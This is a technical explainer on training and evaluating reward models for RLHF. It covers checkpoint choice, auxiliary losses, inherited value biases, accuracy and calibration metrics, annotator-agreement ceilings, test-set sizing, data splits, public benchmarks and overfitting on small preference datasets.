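| Llama 8B Instruct | GPT-4o-judged set | 69.4 | 56.4 | 54.7 |

The policy gained 5.4 to 6.3 points with the Tülu-based reward models but 0.4 to 2.3 with the Llama-based ones, although the Llama-based models had higher benchmark scores and did better at best-of-16. Malik and colleagues repeated the Llama-based runs with a weaker penalty on drift and found the same gap.

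Other results from Malik and colleagues suggest a possible reason for the drop. They scored eight models' responses to 977 prompts and found that reward models slightly favor text from their own starting model or its relatives. This preference remained when they separated the reward models by training data. In best-of-16 sampling, every candidate comes from the same policy, so a preference for another model's style has little effect on which response is chosen. Reinforcement learning, however, can move the policy towards that style even where it doesn't improve the responses. Malik and colleagues didn't test whether this explains the drop.

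The reward model doesn't have to start from exactly the same checkpoint as the policy. With two reward models that started from the later Tülu reinforcement-learning checkpoint, the policy scored 59.8 and 59.9. A mismatch isn't always harmful. Nemotron-Cascade's policy improved greatly on ArenaHard, though its reward model started from an instruct model that had not been through NVIDIA's post-training. That reward model was also nine times the size of the 8-billion-parameter policy, which may have made up for the mismatch.

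A strong instruct model is the natural first choice if the reward model will be used for best-of-N sampling. For reinforcement learning, the safer default is a late checkpoint from the policy's own post-training lineage, though an outside instruct model is worth testing against it. The evidence for this default comes from a single policy and three Llama-based reward models, so a small trial is worthwhile before a large run.

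### Training first on cheap preferences

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) added a stage called preference model pretraining between language pretraining and training on the final preference data. They built millions of pairs from existing judgements on public websites, using answers on Stack Exchange, comments on Reddit, and Wikipedia edits that other editors had quickly reverted as vandalism. They then fine-tuned on much smaller datasets and compared the results with models that had skipped the extra stage.

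With 500 fine-tuning pairs, the extra training stage clearly improved average accuracy across seven datasets for models above about a billion parameters, but it didn't appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs it still helped the large models, though less. We would expect the benefit to shrink this way if the extra stage teaches something the model could also learn from enough fine-tuning pairs.

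The obvious way to use the web data is to train the model to score the better text above the worse one. Askell and colleagues found that a less direct method worked better. From each pair, they made two new comparisons. In the first, the better text appeared twice, once after the word "good" and once after "bad", and the version marked "good" was the chosen one. In the second, they did the same with the worse text and made the version marked "bad" the chosen one. After fine-tuning, this method led the direct one by 5 points at 500 pairs and by 2 points at 5,000. (These figures compare the two methods, and don't measure the gain over skipping the stage.)

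Their explanation is that the direct method teaches a ranking that the model later has to unlearn. For example, a joke may be the most popular reply to a Reddit post but a bad summary of it. The good-or-bad method ties the score less rigidly to a single ordering of texts. An experiment with synthetic data appeared to support this.

Only one of the seven datasets, on summaries, contains people's preferences between responses to a request. In the others, the model chooses a sensible ending for a passage or makes moral judgements. The comparison also started from a plain pretrained model, whereas many of today's instruct models have already trained on preferences of some kind, so the extra stage may add less. The closest result from a more recent model is in the HelpSteer2 work, where first training on helpfulness ratings added 1.0 to 1.5 points on RewardBench. Those ratings came from paid annotators,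 so the result is better evidence for an intermediate stage in general than for cheap web data. An extra stage is most worth trying when a team has only a few hundred or a few thousand labels of its own.

### How fine-tuning can damage the backbone

Training on preferences can improve a backbone's features for some texts and make them worse for others. One cause is the early gradients, which pass through a randomly initialized reward head. Another is that later updates, while separating the chosen and rejected responses in the training pairs, also change the hidden states of every other text. The training pairs cover a narrow range of prompts, and the Bradley-Terry loss on them doesn't measure whether those other hidden states are still useful.

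Yang and colleagues looked for this damage by comparing a frozen backbone with a trained one. They also tested a remedy that keeps the original next-token layer and trains it alongside the reward head. All the models below started from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model. Of the three tests, only the held-out Unified-Feedback pairs resemble the training data. The other two are HHH-Alignment and human judgements on MT-Bench questions.

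| Training pairs | Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | frozen backbone | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | trained backbone | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | trained, with text loss | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | frozen backbone | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | trained backbone | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | trained, with text loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
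| 400,000 | frozen backbone | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | trained backbone | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | trained, with text loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

With 8,000 pairs, training the backbone instead of freezing it raised accuracy on familiar data by 3.9 points but lowered it on HHH-Alignment by 3.7. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that training distorted the backbone's features. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because the two methods tied on MT-Bench and HHH-Alignment is a small test set. With 40,000 pairs, the trained backbone scored higher on all three tests.

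The text loss has more consistent support, with gains in every comparison. With 40,000 pairs, the model with the text loss came within 0.6 points of the plain model trained on 400,000 on familiar data, and beat it on the other two tests. Its total loss is

(1 − α) × Bradley-Terry loss + α × text loss,

where the text loss is −log σ(β log π) and π is the probability that the next-token layer assigns to the whole chosen response. The team set β to 0.1 and α to 0.01.

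The polite note to the neighbour has 25 tokens. If their log-probabilities average −2, then log π is −50, β log π is −5 and the text loss is 5.007. A score gap of 0.9 gives a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.341, so the total is 0.99 × 0.341 + 0.01 × 5.007 = 0.388. For a response this improbable, −log σ(z) is almost equal to −z, so the text loss is about 0.1 times the ordinary fine-tuning loss on demonstrations. Multiplying by α brings the weight of that fine-tuning loss down to about a thousandth. Even this small weight on writing the chosen response pushes the backbone to keep the features it needs for language.

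Yang and colleagues reach this loss by imagining a policy that exploits the reward model. To the Bradley-Terry loss they add the best result any policy could achieve, counting its average score minus β times its drift from a reference model. The policy that achieves it has a known form, with probabilities proportional to

π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β).

Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the preference probabilities, so we can set the average score of the chosen responses to 0. The added term then equals a constant minus β times the average log-probability that this policy writes the chosen responses. Minimizing the term therefore makes those responses more likely, as fine-tuning on demonstrations does.

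Calculating this policy's probabilities exactly would require a sum over every possible response, so the team uses the next-token layer in place of the policy. This layer shares hidden states with the reward head but may not match the policy in the derivation, so the argument motivates the method without proving that it works. The team also tried DPO losses in place of the fine-tuning loss. The versions performed about equally with 400,000 pairs, but with 40,000 the fine-tuning version led on HHH-Alignment, scoring 78.7 against 76.6 and 71.6 for the two DPO versions.

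The models with the text loss in the table above also had an extra layer in the reward head, which might account for some of the gain. For RewardBench, the team used a single linear layer in both kinds of model to remove this difference.

| Backbone | Training pairs | Plain loss | With text loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 | 64.5 | 69.5 |
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 | 68.2 | 71.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 40,000 | 68.2 | 78.3 |
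| Mistral 7B | 400,000 | 76.3 | 79.5 |

The gain is again larger with less data. Mistral's 10-point gain calls for some caution, because about 6 of those points come from the reasoning part, where accuracy rose from 57.9 to 82.5. Label smoothing raised accuracy on that part to 79.7, which suggests that the plain model did unusually badly there. The other three parts also improved.

The team then tested whether the text loss helps when developers use the scores. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback stood in for human judgement. It labelled 20,000 pairs, on which the team trained new reward models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. In best-of-N sampling with the new 7-billion-parameter models, the version with the text loss picked responses that the stand-in rated about 1.5 points above the starting level, compared with 0.5 for the plain version. In reinforcement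 learning, the stand-in's ratings for the plain version began to fall early in training while that version's own scores kept rising, whereas both rose with the text loss. However, the team did not penalise drift, which made overoptimisation more likely than in most recipes.

Askell and colleagues had already added a similar loss in 2021, training their models to imitate the better text in each pair, and reported that it helped transfer to new datasets. The text loss is sensible to try on a small dataset, since two groups found a benefit and it requires no extra data. It adds a weight to tune, and Yang and colleagues needed a value of α ten times smaller for the plain linear head.

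### Values that come with the backbone

A reward model also inherits tendencies from its backbone that no annotator chose. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) gave ten leading reward models one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked the answers by score. They used a psychological dictionary to group the words into agency, which covers individual achievement (success, skills), and communion, which covers relationships (love, friends).

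Reward models that started from Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those that started from Gemma. On average, the ten highest-scoring words for a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words, while those for a Llama-based model included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever, so neither family simply scores certain words highly whatever the question.

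These ten models differ in training data as well as in backbone, so Christian and colleagues also looked at the language models they came from. The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the instruct versions of Gemma and Llama assign to the words, and in those of the pretrained versions. They then worked out what reward would turn one model into the other. In theory, that reward for a word is proportional to log q − log p, where p is the word's probability under the first model and q its probability under the second. This formula can give large values to words that neither model would use. A rise from one in a trillion to one in a billion counts as 6.9. They therefore weighted each difference by the average of the two probabilities:

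½(p + q) × (log q − log p).

In a comparison going from a small Gemma model to a small Llama model, "Freedom" had the highest value in the shared vocabulary, and "Love" had the second lowest, after a formatting mark. "Freedom" had a higher value than "Love" in all 21 tested pairings of Gemma and Llama instruct models, which had up to 70 billion parameters. The difference tended to grow with model size.

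To see whether preference data removes the bias, they trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B on the same pairs with the same settings. In the run on 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between the two narrowed over the first 4,000 of about 9,600 steps, then stayed roughly constant. Across runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, the gap was smaller with more data, and removing most of it took about 100,000 pairs. A third reward model, from Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, favoured communion words even more than Gemma's did, and the gap between it and the other two did not close with that many pairs.

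One-word answers are an unusual test because preference datasets contain few of them. The labels therefore provide little information about how to rank "love" against "freedom", and the starting model determines the rest. The bias might be much weaker on full responses, where the labels provide more information. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in high-scoring answers of up to nine words or word pieces, but those are still short. Christian and colleagues also measured only scores, so it is unknown how much the bias would affect a policy trained with the reward model. The result matters most for small datasets and for questions the preference data barely covers.

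Protecting the backbone's features may protect these tendencies too. Christian and colleagues included reward models that Yang and colleagues had trained with the text loss, and found a large gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based ones even after more than 630,000 pairs. The text loss may be the cause, but these models also differ from the others in their training data. Training the same two backbones on the same pairs, with and without the text loss, would show whether the loss is responsible.

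## Measuring a reward model on held-out preferences

Developers compare losses, reward heads and starting checkpoints by testing the trained reward models on preference pairs kept out of training. Each model scores both responses in a pair, and the developer records the gap between the scores, Δ. The common measures all summarise these gaps, but each does so incompletely.

### Four summaries of the same gaps

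Preference accuracy is the share of pairs with Δ above zero. It suits best-of-N sampling, where only the order matters. It doesn't measure the size of the gap, so a pair ordered correctly by 0.01 counts as much as one ordered correctly by 5. It also depends on how the code counts ties. A broken model that gives every response the same score gets 0% if the code tests for Δ > 0 and 100% if it tests for Δ ≥ 0.

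Validation loss is the average Bradley-Terry loss on the validation pairs. It penalises confident mistakes, but a few of them can dominate the average. One pair with a gap of −20 adds 0.02 to the average over 1,000 pairs, which is as large as many real differences between checkpoints.

The mean score gap is the average of Δ. It usually rises during training as the model separates the responses, but it has no natural target value, because doubling every score doubles the gap without changing how any pair is ranked. The mean gap can also be positive when the model ranks most pairs wrongly. For example, if Δ is −0.1 for nine pairs and 5 for a tenth, the mean gap is 0.41 but the accuracy is only 10%.

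Calibration measures how well the predicted probabilities σ(Δ) match annotators' choices. If the model gives the higher-scoring response an 80% chance in each of 500 pairs, annotators should have chosen that response in about 400 of them. Calibration means little without accuracy, because a model that gives every pair 50% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't predict which response annotators prefer.

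### Why loss and accuracy can part

Suppose a model orders 70% of pairs correctly and every gap has the same size g, with the wrong sign on the other 30%. A correct pair has a loss of log(1 + exp(−g)), and a wrong pair has the same loss plus g. The average is therefore

log(1 + exp(−g)) + 0.3g.

The derivative is zero when σ(−g) = 0.3, so the best uniform gap is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Three models with identical orderings then get very different results:

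| Size of every gap | Accuracy | Loss | Mean score gap | Confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 70% | 0.611 | 0.34 | 70.0% | 0 points |
| 1 | 70% | 0.613 | 0.40 | 73.1% | 3.1 points |
| 4 | 70% | 1.218 | 1.60 | 98.2% | 28.2 points |

The model with gaps of 4 orders 70% of pairs correctly, but its loss is higher than that of an uninformative model (0.693). It has the largest mean score gap of the three, so a developer who tracked only that number would think it was the best.

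Accuracy and loss can also disagree in the other direction. A model that orders every pair correctly with a reward gap of 0.02 has an accuracy of 100% and a loss of 0.683. A model with reward gaps of 3 that orders one pair in ten incorrectly has an accuracy of 90% but a lower loss of 0.349.

To distinguish errors in the scale of the scores from errors in their ordering, a developer can divide each model's scores by the positive constant that minimizes its validation loss, then compare the models' losses. This rescaling leaves accuracy unchanged. For the model with gaps of 4, the best constant is 4.72, which lowers the loss to 0.611. If two checkpoints differ in loss before rescaling but not after, they differ only in scale. The check is useful for deciding when to stop training, because validation loss can rise while accuracy holds steady.

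### Checking calibration

*RewardUQ* (2026), a paper on reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, defines expected calibration error as the average distance between the predicted probability and the true one. No one knows the true probability for a single pair, so developers group pairs with similar predictions into bins and use the observed share in each bin instead. Here is an invented example with 1,000 pairs:

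| Average prediction for the higher-scoring response | Pairs | Share in which annotators chose it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 400 | 54% | 1 point |
| 70% | 300 | 65% | 5 points |
| 90% | 300 | 78% | 12 points |

Weighting each difference by its share of the pairs gives an average of 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.3 × 12 = 5.5 points. The model is overconfident, mostly on the pairs where its predicted probabilities are highest.

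Preference datasets usually store the chosen response in a fixed position, which can spoil this calculation. If code bins pairs by σ(Δ), the chosen response wins every pair in every bin, whatever the model predicted. The table avoids this by using the probability of the higher-scoring response, which is always at least 50%. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) always places the preferred item second, and gives this as the reason its calibration diagrams cover only half of the probability range. Half the range is enough because a 30% chance for one response is a 70% chance for the other, but only five of ten bins spread over the whole range are then used.

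The observed share is unreliable in bins with few pairs. With 20 pairs and a true rate of 80%, it can be off by 17 points through chance alone. Because the error measure takes absolute values, these differences add up instead of cancelling. A small test set therefore makes even a well-calibrated model look worse than it is.

Published calibration results for plain Bradley-Terry models are harder to find than accuracies. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tested every Bradley-Terry model from the RewardBench 2 leaderboard on questions with one good response among four. However, its chart covers only the ten best-calibrated models, which are a poor guide to a typical one.

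For models that output probabilities over ratings, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports accuracy and calibration error on RewardBench. The untrained 32-billion-parameter Qwen baseline has an accuracy of 69.6% and a calibration error of 26.7%. Training on preferences changes these to 81.0% and 10.6%, and adding labels for good, normal and bad responses gives 90.9% and 5.2%. Some of the drop in calibration error follows from higher accuracy alone. A judge that is always certain has a calibration error equal to its error rate, so making fewer mistakes lowers its calibration error even if it is still always certain.

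### The ceiling set by disagreement

Even a perfect model cannot match every label when annotators disagree. Stiennon and colleagues found that annotators in their summarisation data agreed with each other 72% of the time. The highest accuracy a model can reach depends on this agreement rate but is not equal to it.

For any pair, let q be the share of annotators who prefer the more popular response. Two independent annotators agree if both pick that response or both pick the other, which has probability

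q² + (1 − q)².

A model maximizes its expected accuracy on a pair by choosing the response most annotators prefer, which matches a single annotator's label with probability q. The maximum expected accuracy is therefore the average of q across pairs, which depends on how the disagreement is spread among them.

At one extreme, annotators are unanimous on some pairs and choose at random on the rest. Agreement is 100% on the unanimous pairs and 50% on the others, so an average agreement of 72% means that 44% of pairs are unanimous. The best accuracy a reward model can then achieve is 0.44 × 100% + 0.56 × 50% = 72%.

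At the other extreme, every pair is equally noisy. Solving q² + (1 − q)² = 0.72 gives q = (1 + √0.44)/2, so the best possible accuracy is about 83%. All other mixtures fall between these limits, because q is a concave function of a pair's agreement rate.

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports two agreement rates, one for the annotators who supplied the training data and one for a separate group who supplied none. The same calculation gives these ranges:

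| Annotators and data | Agreement | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, training data | 72% | 72% to 83% |
| Summaries, pairs from one 1.3-billion-parameter model | 68.6% | 69% to 80% |
| InstructGPT, training annotators | 72.6% | 73% to 84% |
| InstructGPT, separate annotators | 77.3% | 77% to 87% |

On the pairs in the second row, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with annotators 70.8% of the time, slightly more often than annotators agreed with each other. The model may still have had room to improve, because a model can learn what most people prefer, while each annotator's judgment includes that person's own noise.

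Repeated labels can narrow the range of possible ceilings. In the second row, if every pair were equally noisy, an annotator would agree with the majority of three others 74.4% of the time. If annotators were unanimous on some pairs and chose at random on the rest, that rate would stay at 68.6%. The measured rate for groups of three or more was 74.4%, with a standard error of 2 points. The ceiling was therefore probably closer to 80% than to 69%, which would leave the reward model room to improve by several points.

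The ceiling also depends on which responses the developers pair. In the summarisation work, agreement ranged from about 65% when the least proficient annotators compared two varied samples from one policy to about 85% when the most proficient compared a sample with a human-written reference. Researchers agreed with one another about 95% of the time after discussing a comparison, so some of the disagreement came from things one reader had missed rather than from differences in taste.

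Papers on newer datasets often report agreement as a statistic that can't be converted into a ceiling on accuracy. For HelpSteer3-Preference, from 2025, Wang and colleagues give weighted kappas of 0.896 for general tasks, 0.894 for science and engineering, 0.897 for code and 0.857 for multilingual tasks. Their kappa corrects for chance and penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. On their scale from −3 to 3, if two annotators prefer different responses and each calls their choice "slightly better", they differ by 2 and the penalty is 4. If each calls their choice "much better", they differ by 6 and the penalty is 36. Kappa can therefore stay high even when annotators disagree fairly often about which response is better.

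The team's filtering also raised these kappas. Held-out pairs filtered the same way have a higher accuracy ceiling than unfiltered ones, so accuracies from two datasets aren't comparable. Using the majority of three labels for each test pair also raises the ceiling, from 83% to 92% in the equally noisy case above.

### How many pairs a test needs

An accuracy a measured on n independent pairs has a 95% interval of about

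a ± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n).

At 70% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is ±6.4 points with 200 pairs, ±2.8 with 1,000, and ±1 with about 8,000. Lambert suggests evaluating on 50 to 200 examples for the small training scripts that accompany his book, so that developers can run the evaluation while tuning settings. A test of that size is large enough to detect reversed labels or a reward head that never learned, but too small to distinguish two learning rates whose accuracies differ by 2 points.

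The formula understates the uncertainty when several pairs share a prompt, because a model that misinterprets the prompt may misrank all of them. Suppose 1,000 pairs come from 100 prompts, ten pairs each, and the correlation between results for the same prompt is 0.2. The 1,000 pairs then carry about as much information as 357 independent ones, and the interval widens to ±4.8 points. Developers can account for this with a bootstrap, which draws whole prompts at random with replacement, recalculates the accuracy, and repeats this a few thousand times to measure how much the accuracy varies.

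Two checkpoints need fewer pairs to compare if both score the same ones. Suppose checkpoint A gets 700 of 1,000 pairs right and checkpoint B gets 725:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 665 | 35 |
| A wrong | 60 | 240 |

The checkpoints agree on 905 of the 1,000 pairs, so only the other 95 can show which one is better. McNemar's test uses just these 95. If A and B were equally accurate, the pairs would split like coin tosses, and a split at least as uneven as 60 to 35 would happen about 1.4% of the time. The corresponding interval for the difference is 2.5 ± 1.9 points, so B is probably better, though perhaps by less than a point. If the same results came from two separate sets of 1,000 pairs, the interval would be 2.5 ± 4.0 points, which is inconclusive.

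Pairing helps more when the models disagree less often. With the same 2.5-point difference but about 400 disputed pairs, the interval would be ±3.9 points, almost as wide as for separate samples. Checkpoints from one training run tend to make similar mistakes, so comparisons between them benefit most from pairing. To compare losses the same way, the developer subtracts one model's loss from the other's on each pair, then divides the standard deviation of those differences by √n to get the standard error.

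None of these intervals covers the variation between training runs. If checkpoints A and B come from different recipes, B may score higher only because of its random seed, so comparing the recipes requires several runs of each.

Choosing the best of many runs also inflates its score. If ten equally good models are tested on independent sets of 1,000 pairs, the highest accuracy will be about 2 points above the true value on average. Sharing a test set reduces the inflation, because the models' errors overlap, but doesn't remove it. Stiennon and colleagues trained models with 3 to 10 random seeds and kept the one that did best on a development part of the validation data. They reserved 1,913 posts for model selection and left them out of the paper's evaluations.

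### Keeping test pairs separate

A random split of pairs can put the same response in both training and test data. Suppose an annotator ranks four notes to the neighbour, which makes six pairs. If five go into training and one into the test set, both test responses also appear in training, and the training labels may imply their order. The model can then get the test pair right by memorizing the responses. Developers should therefore split by prompt, so that all the pairs from one prompt stay on the same side.

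Splitting by prompt isn't enough if users send many versions of one request. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI split the data by user ID, so the validation and test sets contained no prompts from users in the training set. It also limited each user to 200 prompts and removed prompts that shared a long opening with another. Checking for shared openings catches reused templates but misses rewordings such as "ask Sam to turn the music down after eleven" and "write a note about my neighbour's late-night music".

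A split by prompt also leaves the same annotators in both the training and held-out sets. To measure the effect, OpenAI divided its annotators into five groups and trained five reward models, each on four of the groups, using three seeds. Accuracy was 69.6 ± 0.9% on the group left out and 72.4 ± 0.4% on the annotators in the training set. The 2.8-point drop is small, so the models had mostly learned preferences that the annotators shared. But all five groups had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions, so the result is weak evidence about people outside the project. The 77.3% agreement rate came from separately hired annotators, so it isn't the ceiling for the 69.6%.

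The reliability of the test labels matters too. For model selection, Stiennon and colleagues kept only high-confidence labels. Annotators rated their confidence on a nine-point scale, and the team chose a cutoff for each annotator above which it expected their labels to agree with researchers' labels 80% of the time.

We can estimate the benefit of filtering by treating the researchers' judgement as correct and assuming that the mistakes of models and annotators are unrelated. When a share t of the labels is correct, a real difference in accuracy between two models shrinks by a factor of 2t − 1. A real difference of 5 points appears as 2.2 points when 72% of labels are correct, and as 3.0 points when 80% are. Detecting it with the noisier labels takes about 1.9 times as many pairs, so the filter is worthwhile if it keeps more than about 54% of pairs. But confident labels come mostly from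 easy pairs, and a model chosen on those may not be the most accurate on close pairs. Stiennon and colleagues filtered only the validation data this way. Dropping the less confident labels from the training data made the reward model less accurate.

### Breaking accuracy down

A reward model's overall accuracy can hide a systematic fault, such as a preference for long answers. To test for this preference, Stiennon and colleagues asked annotators to improve existing summaries with small edits. Other annotators and the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model then compared each edited summary with the original.

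| Effect of the edit | Reward model preferred the edit | People preferred the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Made it shorter | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| Made it longer | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| All edits | 83.7% | 85.6% |

The reward model is within 2 points of people over all edits, but 10 points behind on edits that shortened the summary. These figures come from the paper's appendix, and its main text gives slightly different ones. Any developer can run a similar check without new labels by reporting accuracy separately for pairs where the chosen response is longer and pairs where it is shorter. A rule that uses only length is a useful baseline, and in the summarisation data it agreed with annotators on 54% to 57% of pairs.

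The source of the responses can also mislead. If a test set pairs a strong model with a weak one, a reward model can score well by recognising the strong model's style. Stiennon and colleagues avoided this by measuring agreement only on pairs whose two summaries came from the same policy. Their reward models were about 62% accurate on pairs from a policy trained with human feedback, while the larger reward model was 70.8% accurate on pairs from a supervised policy. Developers who plan to use reinforcement learning should therefore include some test pairs from policies already trained with it.

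Constructed pairs can expose faults that are rare in ordinary test data. The 6.7-billion-parameter model scored a correct summary higher than one with the people's roles reversed in 97.4% of cases. But it scored a post's title higher than the same title written twice in only 58.4% of cases, compared with 84.6% for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which was less accurate on ordinary pairs.

Accuracy has a wider confidence interval on a subset than on the full test set. If 1,000 pairs cover five domains equally, each domain has 200 pairs and an interval of about ±6 points. A 4-point drop on code is weak evidence of a problem, especially if the developer noticed it only after looking at all five domains.

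### Public benchmarks

Held-out pairs from the training source show whether a reward model has learned that source's preferences. These pairs have the same kinds of prompts, annotators and response-writing models as the training data, so a good result doesn't show that the reward model will do well elsewhere. Public benchmarks test it on unfamiliar data and let teams compare results, but they may favor qualities that a team's own annotators don't care about.

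RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts. Malik and colleagues took about 70% of them from unreleased human conversations and checked the prompts for overlap with twenty common evaluations of language models. Most labels depend on correctness rather than personal preference. For example, programs check whether a response followed a precise instruction, and a factuality label is used only if two language models agree on it. The ceiling on accuracy from annotator disagreement therefore doesn't apply, and 84% accuracy on RewardBench 2 isn't comparable with 70% on human preferences.

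Picking the one good response out of four is also harder than choosing between two. A model that beats each rejected response 90% of the time could get anywhere from 70% to 90% of the questions right, depending on whether its mistakes fall on the same questions. Scores on RewardBench 2 are about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench. These are some of the leading entries in Malik and colleagues' published table:

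| Model | Type | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | scalar | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit, Qwen2.5 72B | language-model judge | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | language-model judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
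| Claude Opus 4 | language-model judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| Malik and colleagues' own, Llama 3.1 70B | scalar | 76.1 | 81.3 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 88.4 | 86.5 | 88.3 |

The judges in this table are 2025 models, so newer ones may score higher. An 8-billion-parameter scalar model has the highest average, but Gemini scores 12 points higher in maths, which matters more than the average when training a policy on maths.

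The average gives each of the six domains equal weight, although Focus has 495 prompts and Ties only 102. The small domains therefore add most of the uncertainty. If we treat Ties as an ordinary accuracy, the top model's average has an interval of about ±2 points, roughly the size of its lead over the second-place model. The top model's score on precise instructions, which has 160 prompts, has an interval of about ±7 points.

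Ties is the only domain whose score also depends on the size of the gaps between rewards. Suppose a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, and the reward model scores red 2.0, green 1.4 and the wrong answer, grey, 1.1. Both right answers score higher than the wrong one, so the order is correct. But the model loses credit because the gap between red and green (0.6) is larger than the gap between green and grey (0.3).

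Wang and colleagues argue that the original RewardBench no longer separates the best models, some of which now score above 95%. It also contains clues unrelated to quality. In its maths section, the correct solutions put the final answer in a box and the incorrect ones put it after a heading, so a model can choose correctly from the formatting alone. The team used RM-Bench and JudgeBench instead, and its best scalar models scored 82.4% and 73.7% on them, respectively.

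A benchmark can also lose value because developers tune their models to it. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench correlated less strongly for other teams' models than for their own, which they had not tuned on either version. They suggest that other teams may have fitted their models to the first version. Choosing checkpoints by benchmark score, as the HelpSteer2 team did with RewardBench, has a similar but milder effect. It is safer to choose settings and checkpoints on the project's own validation pairs and use the public benchmark only for the final model, though neither score guarantees a good policy.

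## Why reward models overfit small preference datasets

A preference dataset gives a reward model very few labels relative to the model's size. A model with 8 billion weights trained on 32,000 pairs has 250,000 adjustable weights per label, and each label is a single bit that records which response the annotator preferred. Supervised fine-tuning gets more training signal from the same amount of text, because a 200-token demonstration supplies 200 next-token targets.

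Disagreement among annotators reduces the information further. Suppose 75% of annotators prefer the more popular response in every pair, and developers collect one label per pair. Each label then carries only 0.19 bits of information about which response most people prefer, by Shannon's formula for a noisy channel. The 32,000 labels together carry about 6,000 bits, or 750 bytes.

A preference label doesn't record why a response won. In one pair, the annotator chose a polite note to a neighbour over a threat. The polite note is friendlier, gives a reason, ends with thanks and is nine tokens longer. Any of these differences would explain the choice, and the loss doesn't distinguish between them. This is one reason *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* trains judges on written critiques.

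### Once every pair is in order

A reward model can memorise a small dataset even when its backbone is frozen and only its linear head is trained. If the hidden state has 4,096 entries, the head has a vector w of 4,096 weights, and the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses is w·(h_c − h_r), where h_c and h_r are their hidden states. For up to 4,096 pairs whose hidden-state differences are linearly independent, some w gives every pair a gap of exactly 1, even if the labels are random.

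*From Approximation to Emergence* describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. Logistic regression has a well-known problem when the data are separable, meaning that a model can order every training pair correctly. If every reward gap Δ is positive, multiplying all the scores by any number above 1 widens every gap and lowers every pair's loss. When all the gaps equal 1, 2, 4 or 8, the average loss is 0.313, 0.127, 0.018 or 0.0003 respectively. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so no finite set of scores minimises it.

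In practice, the reward gap Δ between the preferred and rejected responses stays finite because training stops. A pair's gradient weight shrinks roughly as exp(−Δ), so under plain gradient descent the gap on an isolated pair grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Training for ten times as many steps adds about 2.3 to the gap. The model's final confidence therefore depends partly on how long developers train it.

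If a pair has labels in both directions, the reward gap that minimizes the loss is finite. Most datasets keep only one label per pair, though, so a wrong label often has no correct label to offset it.

Suppose, as before, that 75% of annotators prefer the more popular response in each pair. Two annotators then agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). If a model has memorised the first annotator's labels with a gap of 4 on every pair, its average loss on the second annotator's labels is 0.018 + 0.375 × 4 = 1.518, more than twice the 0.693 of a model that scores all responses equally. A gap of 1.10 in favour of the more popular response would give a loss of 0.562. These figures are for new labels on the same pairs. On new pairs, how much memorisation raises the loss depends on how often the features the model used to memorise the labels occur in other responses.

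### One comparison that goes wrong

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example in which a single label ruins the result. Three options have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare options 1 and 2 a thousand times, but options 1 and 3 only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators prefer option 1 to either alternative with probability σ(1), or about 0.731.

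The thousand comparisons give an accurate estimate of the first gap. With 731 wins to 269, the loss is lowest at a gap of log(731/269) = 1.00, and chance typically moves this estimate by about 0.07. The single comparison between options 1 and 3 gives little information about their true gap. Even so, the loss always falls further as the winner's fitted lead grows, so the lead grows without limit. Option 3 wins this comparison with probability 0.27, and a policy that picks the highest-scoring option then picks option 3, whose true reward is 0.

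A validation set might barely show the mistake. If it has the same mix of comparisons, about one pair in a thousand involves option 3. Suppose training stops when option 3 leads by 10. The expected loss on that rare pair is then 7.3 instead of 0.6, which raises the average validation loss by only about 0.007. Optimizing a policy for high scores would still lead it to option 3.

Zhu and colleagues prove a general version of the example. For any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, they construct a three-option problem in which, with probability at least 9%, the fitted model's expected loss is arbitrarily far above the best possible. They get the 9% by multiplying a 36% chance that the rare comparison occurs exactly once by a 26% chance that the worse option wins it.

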